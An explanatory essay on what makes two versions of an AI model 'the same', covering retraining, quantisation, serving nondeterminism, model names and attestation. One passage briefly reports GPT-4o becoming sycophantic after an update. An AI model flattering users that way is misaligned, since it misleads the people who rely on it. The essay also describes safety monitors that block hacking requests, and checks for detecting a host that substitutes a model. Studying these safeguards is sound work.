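# When a retrained AI model counts as the same model

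## What changes when a model is retrained, and what "same" can mean

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is physically a very large file of numbers set by training. Developers usually train the model further after release, compress it so that it costs less to run, copy it onto thousands of machines, and eventually replace it, often under the same name. Other companies adapt published models. Whether two of these versions count as the same model matters to anyone who has tested one and wants to rely on another, and to anyone bound by a contract or law that uses the term "the model" without defining it. Similar questions arise in the philosophy of identity, in biologists' arguments over species, and in how chemists decide that two samples are the same substance.

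In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, evaluated two versions of a model under the same name, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April. AISI tested whether it could complete an attack from start to finish on two simulated computer networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier version took over the whole of one network, a 32-step course named "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts and could not complete the other, "Cooling Tower". AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10.

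A month later, the earlier post's finding on "Cooling Tower" plainly no longer held. Its other finding is harder to judge, because two versions with the same success rate would differ by at least as much as 3 and 6 successes in samples of ten more than a third of the time (by Fisher's exact test). AISI concluded that "later iterations of the same model" can change its estimates of what the most advanced systems can do.

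The shared name also confused a public debate. Some commentators held that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traced part of the disagreement to test results from an early internal version, which performed very close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger. In Epoch's view, the doubters "weren't necessarily wrong" because they were talking about a different version.

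OpenAI faced a similar question in December 2024. It had run some of its tests of a model named o1 on a near-final version and then trained that version a little more before release. According to *Scope of testing*, a page of the o1 system card (the safety document that OpenAI published with the model), the company judged that the earlier results still applied because the later improvements were incremental and "the base model remained the same". Here "the same" refers only to the base that both versions share. OpenAI did not claim that the released model was the one it had tested.

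### How developers make and remake a model

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. The weights and the architecture, which is the plan of which units connect to which, together determine what the model computes. In training, a program runs the model on an example, measures the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and moves on to the next example. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training, and a long run produces many. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps near the end of a training run for Apertus, a family of openly published language models, and testing the effect of averaging the last few. A finished model may therefore be an average of several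 checkpoints, and its weights may not match those at any single moment of training.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet behave much like an assistant. Post-training then shapes it for use. The developer may train it on chosen examples from one field, such as radiological images, or use reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets its specification, so they produce a number of similar versions that they never release.

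Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller and more specialised set of data. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, found people using the term for updating all the weights, for updating the weights while holding some layers fixed, and for training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added alongside the originals. They classify 48 ways of altering an existing model, some of which leave the weights unchanged, such as giving the model retrieved documents along with the user's question.

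"Retraining" is an equally loose term. Afdideh and colleagues define it as updating a trained model on newer or additional data, and they include everything from a run over the full dataset to a stream of small updates. They also point out that first training and retraining both work by adjusting weights, but differ in purpose and data. The starting point can differ too, since a new pretraining run begins from random weights and fine-tuning begins from an existing checkpoint.

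Quantisation makes a new version of a model without the usual further training, by storing its weights at lower numerical precision. A 16-bit format can represent 65,536 different values and a 4-bit format only 16, so the conversion program rounds each weight to the nearest value on a coarse scale, with a separate scale for each small group of weights. Nearly every weight changes slightly, and the model takes up much less memory.

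*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes quantisation as changing the values of the weights "while preserving model functionality", though this is only roughly true. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tested whether a checker can catch a provider that promises the 16-bit model but serves a compressed one. The checker did so reliably for three of the four small models tested. For the fourth, the 8-bit version was so close to the original that, at a 1% false alarm rate, the checker caught under 4% of cases on programming prompts.

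Distillation differs in that the new model need not inherit any weights from the old one. The developer collects the outputs of one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to imitate them. The student is usually smaller. Distillation doesn't always need much data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way on as few as 1,000 examples.

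A person who types a question into a chatbot is using a served system, which consists of a model's weights plus a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's words), filters, tools, settings, software and hardware. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with an interface, web access and other parts. A change of settings can be enough for a new product name. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as "the same underlying model" as GPT-5.5, run with a setting that uses more computing power in parallel on each request. The company generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's, and it tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could change the risk. The two products apparently share one set of weights, whereas the name Mythos Preview covered at least two sets.

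### One thing, and things exactly alike

Philosophers distinguish two meanings of "identical". Two things are qualitatively identical to the degree that they share properties, so two poodles are more alike than a poodle and a Great Dane. Numerical identity is the relation each thing has only to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* ties it to Leibniz's Law, the principle that if x and y are the same thing, everything true of x is true of y. So if something is true of one and false of the other, they are two different things.

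Things can be the same in either sense without being the same in the other. Two copies of a weights file on two servers contain exactly the same numbers, but they are two files, since somebody can delete one and keep the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* gives the example of a pan that is cold at one time and hot at another. The pan has changed, but it is still one pan.

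Unlike the pan, a checkpoint does not change once it is saved, and further training writes a different file. So when people say that a model "got better in May", they must be using "model" for something that can outlast a change of weights, such as a product, a name or a line of successive checkpoints. This reading makes sense of the AISI case. One checkpoint can complete "Cooling Tower" and the other, as far as the tests showed, could not, so by Leibniz's Law they are two checkpoints. They can still be two iterations of one model, provided that "model" means the sort of thing that has iterations.

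Philosophers also distinguish a type from its tokens, the individual instances of it. The word "banana" contains three tokens of one type, the letter a. Similarly, a developer may run ten thousand copies of one set of weights. A tester who reports that the model refused a request has watched one copy but is making a claim about the type. Generalizing this way is safe enough for exact copies, because a computer can check that two files match number for number.

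It is less clear how much a copy can change and still count as the same model. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), which draws a family tree of models on the public sharing site Hugging Face, treats both exact duplicates and quantised versions as end points with no descendants. It does so for practical reasons, because quantised versions make the tree ambiguous and 99.41% of those on the site had no descendants.

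### The same what?

The British philosopher Peter Geach argued that "x is the same as y" is incomplete until one supplies a noun, as in "x is the same A as y". He illustrated this with an invented word, "surman". A surman is a man, and two men are the same surman if they share a surname, so two unrelated Joneses are the same surman but different men. Geach drew the radical conclusion that there is no plain identity, only sameness relative to some noun. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on identity finds his argument for this unsuccessful. His more modest point still holds, that anyone who calls two things the same, and means more than that a thing is itself, should be able to supply the noun.

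*Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”*, a forum post on AI safety, describes a set-up in which two AIs debate and a third judges. One can call them three different AIs, because training rewards them for different things, or one AI, because a developer fine-tuned all three from the same weights. The post distinguishes "pretrain identity", which two models have if they come from the same pretraining run, from "parameter identity", which requires identical weights. It also lists senses based on shared memory, shared context (the text that the AI is working from) and shared reward.

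Published papers also differ on what counts as the same model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification* counts a compressed version and its original as sharing "the same model identity", even though the checker could usually tell them apart. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a guide to running and measuring such models, warns that "a family name is not enough" to identify what produced a result. An exact rerun with a compressed model requires the fixed revision, the parent checkpoint, the version of the conversion program and several other details. The two usages are compatible because the first paper is about catching a provider that swaps in some other model, while the second is about reproducing a number.

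Some nouns work better than others in the phrase "the same ___". As a minimum standard, logic requires the phrase to express an equivalence relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* defines this as a relation that is reflexive (everything has it to itself), symmetric (if x has it to y, then y has it to x) and transitive (if x has it to y and y to z, then x has it to z). Such a relation sorts things into groups that never overlap, so the groups can be counted. "Is the same size as" is an equivalence relation. "Weighs within a gram of" is not, because it isn't transitive. A 10.0-gram stone is within a gram of a 10.8-gram stone, which is within a gram of an 11.6-gram stone, but the first and last differ by 1.6 grams.

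### The test family

To compare the different answers, we can apply them all to the eight invented versions below. "R1" is unrelated to DeepSeek's model of that name. A recipe here is the data, code, settings and order of steps a developer uses to train a model. A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, and it determines things like the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

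| Version | How it comes about | Where its weights start |
|---|---|---|
| Base | A developer pretrains a model on general data | Random numbers |
| R1 | The developer post-trains Base and releases the result | Base |
| R1-q | Somebody quantises R1 | R1, rounded, with no new training |
| R1.1 | The developer trains R1 further | R1 |
| Rerun | The developer repeats R1's whole recipe, pretraining included, from a new random seed | New random numbers |
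| R2 | The developer carries out a new pretraining run and sells the result under the same family name | New random numbers |
| Outside tune | Another company fine-tunes R1 | R1 |
| Student | Somebody trains a new model on R1's outputs | Weights of its own |

Most of these have real examples. The Apertus family includes pretrained, instruction-tuned, quantised and distilled checkpoints, all under one name. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint looks like an R1.1, although neither of AISI's posts describes the training between the two versions. A true Rerun is rarer, since few developers would pay for a large pretraining run twice. Researchers do repeat training runs on a smaller scale. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on 150 checkpoints fine-tuned from two base models, and compares the safety scores of those that differ only in their random seed.

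The number of models in the table depends on what counts as the same model. If models are the same only when their weights are identical, there are eight. If they are the same whenever they come from the same pretraining run, there are four, because Base, R1, R1-q, R1.1 and the Outside tune share one run, while Rerun, R2 and Student each have their own. Both criteria are equivalence relations, so neither can be ruled out on logical grounds, and the choice between them is perhaps a convention.

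Depending on the criterion, two versions may count as the same model if they have identical weights, if the whole served system is the same, or if they share a name. They may also count as the same if a developer made them by the same recipe, if one descends from the other or both descend from a common ancestor through a chain of training steps, or if they behave alike across a stated range of inputs. Alternatively, one can choose a version as the reference example and count any other version as the same model if comparison shows it is of the same kind.

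## The same weights, the same served system, the same name

A computer can check whether two weights files are identical by comparing their hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and in practice a file that differs by a single bit gives a different one. If a developer publishes the hash of R1, anyone who has a copy can run the same function on it and compare the strings. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that security work on ordinary software relies on identifiers of this kind. For example, an auditor of a device's built-in software can tie the findings to the hash of the exact file.

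Bit-for-bit identity is the strictest criterion for weights, and it leaves no borderline cases. But comparing hashes cannot show how different two files are. R1, R1-q and a file of random numbers all have different hashes, and nobody could tell from the hashes which two files are close. Saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash, so the parties have to agree on a layout first. Checking requires the file itself, and the developers of most leading commercial models keep their weights private. The bigger problem for anyone relying on test results is that identical weights do not always behave identically.

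### How one set of weights gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. (A token here is a word or piece of a word, unrelated to the philosophers' types and tokens.) At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

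The same weights often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting on Qwen3-235B, an openly published model. The runs produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers then diverged further, because a model chooses each token based on the ones before it.

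The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. The sum (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The lab found that the order changes mainly because of batch size. A server handles many users' requests together, and the size of the group, which depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Engineers commonly blame the many processor cores that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, but a graphics chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data returns exactly the same numbers each time.

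When the researchers substituted routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower, and on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of the fix for SGLang, a program for serving models.

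"Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct, and one prompt on one model can't show how much such differences matter. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, or the number or version of graphics chips, can significantly change responses. It also reports that in models that reason at length before answering, small rounding differences in the first few tokens can grow into different chains of reasoning and affect accuracy. "The same served system" therefore usually has to mean one with the same components and settings, or one whose answers vary in the same way, rather than one that always gives the same answer to the same question.

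A host can also change the model after the hash check. It can download R1's weights, confirm the hash, and then have its software round the numbers while loading them, so that the file on disk is R1 but the model that answers is R1-q. Or it can leave the weights alone and round the intermediate results that the model stores as it works through a text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such changes can be detected. The method fixes the random seed and compares each token from the host with the one that a trusted copy would have chosen. When the host served the model properly, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. With about 300 tokens, the method ranked a 4-bit version as more suspicious than a properly served one more than 99.9% of the time. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the rounding of stored results alone.

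These figures concern detection and don't show how much ability, if any, a compressed model loses. Differences between hosts can still matter in practice. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests of companies hosting Kimi K2, an openly published model from Moonshot AI, in which some hosts reached only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference version on coarse measures of how the model called tools.

In August 2025, users began to complain that the answers from Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the software and equipment that ran the models.

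On 5 August a routing error began to send some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming feature, a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers then greatly increased the share, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose first message reached the wrong server was likely to have later messages sent there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted.

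The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a faulty setting to servers that use Google's TPU chips. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the middle of the reply. The third fault was in the step that picks out the most probable tokens. Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this, and a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the method drop the most probable token. This happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

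Anthropic does not say whether the long-context servers held the same weights as the ordinary ones, so the other two faults are clearer examples of one set of weights behaving in two ways. Both faults arose either after the model's main calculation or in the way the chip carried it out. Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A tester who ran a standard benchmark that month might have got a normal score from a system that was plainly misbehaving for some users.

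### One model under two names

Some differences in serving are deliberate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the two as configurations of one model "sharing identical model weights". Anyone can use Fable, but Anthropic restricts Mythos to vetted people and organisations, for whom it relaxes certain safeguards in areas such as biology and hacking.

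To guard against hacking, a monitor reads Fable's internal activity on every request. If something looks related to hacking, a separate model helps decide whether to block the request. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers blocked requests. The safeguards fired consistently across all of Anthropic's hacking tests, so the company concluded that Fable performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. It therefore published hacking results only for Mythos, which it tested with safeguards off. In one test, Mythos wrote a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) for an old version of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts.

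Someone who wants to know what an ordinary customer can do with Fable learns more from the tests of Opus 4.8, a model with different weights and a different name. Someone worried that the weights could be stolen, or that a hacker could get round the safeguards, needs the Mythos figures. Anthropic calls getting round the safeguards extremely difficult but not impossible.

The name Mythos 5.1 also doesn't always refer to one configuration. Anthropic turned off all the safeguards for the hacking tests, but in one part of its study of the model's conduct, it ran Mythos with every classifier except those for hacking. A model's behavior also depends on its instructions. In Anthropic's tests, it dealt better with harmful requests on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions.

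The example also shows how switching criteria partway through an argument can lead to a false conclusion. Opus 4.8 answers some requests made to Fable 5.1, so by name those are Fable's answers. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so by weights they are the same model. Combining these two claims would make Opus 4.8 the same model as Mythos 5.1, which is false by either criterion.

### Aliases, snapshots and version numbers

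Most customers can't see a model's weights or server settings, so they have to go by its name. Providers offer two main kinds of name. An alias is one that the provider may point at a newer version at any time, while a snapshot name, which often contains a date, is supposed to stay fixed. Git, a system for tracking changes to code, has a similar arrangement. A Git branch is a name that moves forward as people add work, while each saved version has an identifier that Git computes from a hash of its contents. That identifier can't be reassigned to different contents, but a snapshot name stays fixed only as long as the provider keeps its promise.

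Anthropic used to put dates in its model names. A 2025 version of its *Models overview* says that the company usually moved an alias to a new snapshot within a week of release, and advises customers to use the full dated name in finished products. Anthropic then changed its format. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, but "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot and will never point to anything else. The two names have the same format, so a customer has to know the rule to tell which one can move.

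Anthropic's *All models* promised that models with the same snapshot date "are identical across all platforms and do not change". The faults of August 2025 tested that promise because they affected platforms unequally. In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted, while the figure on Amazon's Bedrock platform never rose above 0.18%. On a newer page, Anthropic promises more narrowly that the weights behind a name will not change. The request router, the safety classifiers and the software that picks tokens can change, and updates to them occasionally cause small differences in behaviour. Anthropic also promises there not to update the "configuration" of an existing name, which is hard to reconcile with changing classifiers unless "configuration" has a narrow meaning.

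Version numbers show the order of releases, so 5.1 comes after 5, but each developer decides how large a change must be to get a new number. In the test family, the developer could sell R1.1 as version 1.1, as version 2, or as R1 with no announcement. It could also give R2, which comes from a new pretraining run, a number that makes it look like a small update.

In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o without changing its name. ChatGPT users noticed that the model had become unusually agreeable and reluctant to contradict them, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. Ristea and Mavroudis recount that OpenAI blamed a training update that gave too much weight to short-term signs of user approval, and rolled the update back within four days. In terms of the test family, customers had R1, then an R1.1 under the same name, and then presumably R1 again.

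Ristea and Mavroudis seem to overstate the case when they write that the update made earlier evaluations of the model's persona and reasoning invalid. The evaluations may have been accurate about the version tested, and if the rollback restored that version, they applied to the served model again. The problem was that nobody outside OpenAI could tell which version was answering on a given day.

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou had already raised this complaint in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), which Ristea and Mavroudis cite for the point that providers often change a system without changing its name. One reply to such studies is that a model's behaviour can change without its capability changing. For example, if a model starts wrapping its code in extra formatting, a test program that expects bare code could mark every answer wrong even though the model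 can program as well as before.

### Knowing which system a claim is about

Ristea and Mavroudis try to say exactly what goes wrong when a name stays in use after the system it referred to is gone. They start with a resolution, a rule that maps an identifier, such as a model name, to a particular system configuration, or to nothing. The second case occurred in 2016, for example, when thousands of software projects broke because a small package named left-pad had disappeared from the public registry they fetched it from.

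In their notation, r(i; c) is the configuration that the name i leads to under circumstances c, which might include the date, the user's country or the type of account. A name's resolution is stable over a context C, such as a period of time or a group of users, if r(i; c) is the same configuration for every c in C. They call this referential stability. A claim about a system is bound for use in a given context if the system's name resolves to a configuration and is stable over that context. Otherwise the claim is unbound.

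Suppose a tester reports in March that R1 refuses 95% of a list of dangerous requests, and in June the developer puts R1.1 behind the name "R1". The tester's claim is bound if people use it only between March and May, but unbound over the whole year, even if R1.1 also refuses 95%. Someone who runs the test again in July and gets 80% can't tell whether the tester made a mistake, the two measured differently, or the system changed.

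Ristea and Mavroudis define a configuration to include weights, system prompts, tools, filters, serving software, hardware and anything else that may materially affect the behaviour under test. They call a name unstable when it leads to more than one "materially different" configuration, but stable only when it always leads to the same one. A name that leads to slightly different configurations, none of them materially different, seems to fall between the two. Somebody has to decide how much difference is material, which raises the same problem as the stones in the previous section. A provider could make a hundred updates, each too small to be material, and end up with a system that behaves quite differently from the first.

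To see how stable names are in practice, they studied system_fingerprint, a field that OpenAI returns with answers from one of its older interfaces. In *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, OpenAI tells developers that the fingerprint represents the "backend configuration" the model runs with, and that they can use it to notice changes that might affect whether answers repeat.

Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent requests in groups of 100 from one American account, always with the same prompt and seed and at temperature zero. Two of the names, gpt-4.1 and gpt-4o, are aliases, and the other four refer to dated snapshots.

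| Name requested | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names, including the dated snapshots, leads to a stable enough configuration. The survey does establish the more modest claim that the fingerprint is useless as an identifier. Even the steadiest snapshot showed 37 values in two months, so a researcher who recorded one value in March and a different one in April would have learned almost nothing. OpenAI (2023) had led developers to expect infrastructure changes only "a few times a year".

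It is much less clear whether the systems themselves were unstable in a way that matters. As Ristea and Mavroudis acknowledge, OpenAI has never publicly documented the field's precise meaning, and it now marks the field as deprecated. The survey counted fingerprints and did not compare the answers that came with them, so it can't show that behaviour changed. Comparing the answers would not have settled this either, since Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different answers from one model at temperature zero. A company that runs a model on thousands of machines, with several types of chip and frequent software updates, might well produce dozens of fingerprints from a single set of weights.

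The alias gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, which OpenAI's documentation says the alias pointed to. The May and November 2024 snapshots shared none with any other name. These results fit the innocent explanation that each snapshot had its own fixed weights and ran on a changing collection of set-ups, though they don't rule out changes to the weights. The survey also used a single account and a single prompt, so it may have missed configurations that customers elsewhere, or with other kinds of account, reached.

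If every difference in software or hardware makes a new configuration, the survey probably shows that the names are unstable. But then the names of almost all large online services are unstable too, and few claims about those services are bound. If only differences that materially affect behaviour count, the survey doesn't show that any name was unstable, because it didn't measure behaviour.

### Proving which system answered

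Ristea and Mavroudis suggest two ways to check whether a model has changed. An outsider can send it test questions from time to time and look for statistical signs of a change. The stronger method, cryptographic attestation, needs the provider's help.

A provider can show customers which configuration it is serving by using a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that is meant to keep out even the people who run the machine. The provider loads the weights and serving settings into it and commits at the start to exactly what it has loaded. The hardware certifies a secret key that exists only inside the sealed area, and the software there signs each answer with that key. An attestation report links the key to the particular software and hardware. A customer can check the signature against the report to confirm which configuration produced the answer, without seeing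 the weights. Any change to the configuration produces a different report, so the report identifies a running system as a hash identifies a file.

Attestation requires the provider to take part willingly, set the system up honestly, buy suitable hardware and manage the keys. Ristea and Mavroudis say that the key management needed to attest AI at commercial scale does not yet exist. Attestation also does not protect customers from a provider that controls the whole process.

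A provider could instead offer a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a given model produced a given answer and reveals nothing else about the model. These proofs are still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 986 seconds of preparation and 803 seconds of proving for each token generated by a model with 13 billion weights. An answer of 2,000 tokens would take nearly 23 days of preparation and more than 18 days of proving.

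Even with working attestation, the provider has to choose what the report covers. If it covers the whole served system, every routine software update produces a new report, and testers must decide each time whether their old results still apply. A report on the weights alone would stay the same through routine maintenance, but it would also have stayed the same in August 2025, when a fault outside the weights made Claude put Thai characters into some answers to English questions.

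## The same training recipe run again

Suppose the developer of R1 loses the weights file but still has the recipe. Running the recipe again can mean an exact replay or a fresh run. An exact replay repeats every random choice and calculation of the original run and produces the same file, bit for bit. A fresh run starts from a new random seed, as Rerun does in the test family.

### What an exact replay demands

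Fixing the seed is easy, but an exact replay also has to match the arithmetic. The rounding differences that make a served model's answers vary also arise in training, where they build up because each step starts from the weights the previous step left. Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, point out that two runs with the same initial weights and the same sequence of data can still end at different weights. A developer who wants an exact replay therefore needs the same software and probably the same kind of chips, with the work divided among them in the same way. If the replay succeeds, its hash matches R1's, so it is the same model.

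Repeating a training run requires the complete recipe, which is not always available. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues at Google trained BERT, the company's widely used 2018 language model, 25 times with different random seeds. They had the original code but not the exact training text, so they used a later collection. They also had to change a few settings to get comparable scores, and they still could not reproduce the original BERT exactly.

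Thudi and colleagues treat a recipe as defining a probability distribution over the models it could produce. They study machine unlearning, which means making a model forget one of its training examples. They call an unlearning method exact if it produces the same distribution of models as retraining without that example, and they define this separately for weights and for outputs. R1 and Rerun come from the same distribution in either sense, but they can still differ, as two rolls of the same die can.

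### Different weights, same function

A little randomness is enough to make two runs differ. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training a small, 300-million-weight language model five times with new initial weights and a new data order, five times with only new initial weights, and five times with only a new data order. The standard deviation of the final loss (the error that training reduces) was 0.0082 when both changed, 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. Five runs of each kind give only a rough estimate, but either change alone seems to produce most of the spread.

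Different weights don't always mean different behaviour, however. In a layer of four hidden units, which are between a network's input and its output, each unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a fixed curve to the total, and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. The next layer adds up the four contributions, and their order doesn't affect the sum, apart from rounding. Swapping the first and third units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. Four units can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, so if no two units are identical, reordering them gives 24 different weights files for the same function.

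If the curve is tanh, more files compute the same function. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), a unit that contributes 3 × tanh(2x + 1) makes exactly the same contribution as one with every sign flipped, −3 × tanh(−2x − 1). Each of the four units can be flipped or left alone, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations for each order of the units and 24 × 16 = 384 files in all.

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts more than 10³⁴⁹⁸ orderings of the units in a modest network with three 512-unit layers. The hash criterion treats each one as a different model. A more lenient criterion could count two files as the same model if they differ only in the order of their units. That is still an equivalence relation, and it seems better than hashing, since nobody testing the two files would care about the order.

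Under the lenient criterion, Rerun would be the same model as R1 only if fresh runs differed in nothing but the arrangement of their units. In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues made a weaker conjecture, that the units of two ordinary training runs can be rearranged so that both sets of weights lie in the same "basin", a region of low loss with no ridge between them.

Averaging the weights of two separate training runs usually gives a bad model, because the third unit in one may do the job of the ninetieth in the other. Ainsworth and colleagues wrote three algorithms that reorder the units of model B to match those of model A. One compares how the units respond to data, one compares their weights, and one learns the best order through further training. They then measured the loss at points along the straight line from A's weights to those of the reordered B. The "barrier" is the highest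 loss on that line minus the average loss of A and the reordered B, so a barrier of zero means that no mixture of the two has a higher loss than that average.

The barrier fell to zero for networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it fell to zero for one type of network once Ainsworth and colleagues made the network much wider. On the larger ImageNet, it fell by only 67%. The method failed on narrow networks and early in training. The researchers also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering could connect, though ordinary training does not seem to produce such pairs. A failed search proves little because there are far too many orderings to try, and they describe the conjecture as "essentially impossible to disprove" for networks of realistic width.

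According to *BUMP* (2026), the original demonstration held only for networks with one kind of internal rescaling and 16 to 32 times the usual width. Other researchers then extended it to other kinds of network, and in 2025 a group reported the first success with transformers, the architecture behind language models, using a broader class of symmetries than reordering.

Even a complete success would not show that R1 and Rerun compute the same function, because two models can share a basin and give different answers. In the MNIST experiments, the merged model had a lower loss on test data than either of the two models that were averaged to make it. If those two had been rearrangements of one set of weights, and the algorithm had lined them up perfectly, their average would have been the same model, with the same loss.

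### The same score, different mistakes

Suppose R1 and Rerun are each right on 90 of the same 100 test questions. If both are wrong on k questions, exactly one is right on 20 − 2k questions. That number ranges from 0, when they miss the same 10 questions, to 20, when they have no misses in common. If the mistakes fell independently, both models would be wrong on one question on average, and exactly one would be right on about 18.

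Engineers call it prediction churn when a retrained model answers some cases differently from the old one. A company may retrain a classifier, see that its accuracy is still 90%, and then hear from customers whose cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Average accuracy can't reveal churn, so the company has to compare the two models case by case.

Test questions usually resemble the training data, and reruns can differ more on data that doesn't. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same score on held-out data, which is similar to the training data but set aside for testing. Such a procedure could return a model that relies on the right features or one that relies on a shortcut. They trained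 models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, then stress-tested them, for example on images with added noise or on particular groups of patients. In every application they studied, including medical imaging, language processing and health records, models with similar held-out scores performed differently on the stress tests.

D'Amour and colleagues found that the models got worse under stress by different amounts, depending on the seed. For this reason, Sellam and colleagues distinguish claims about an artifact, such as one BERT checkpoint, from claims about the procedure that produced it. On most tests the original BERT scored within the range of their 25 reruns, but it beat all of them at spotting duplicate questions and did worse than all of them on the SQuAD reading test.

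Seeds also affect modern language models, although most of the evidence comes from small ones. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. The two outliers were both runs at the largest size in which the loss had spiked during training.

Agreement on individual answers, measured with Cohen's κ, was much weaker. κ is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. By the end of training it was about 0.5. On a test with four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means two reruns give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. Models this small get many questions wrong, which leaves more room for disagreement. By comparison, two models that are each right 90% of the time have to agree on at least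 80% of the questions.

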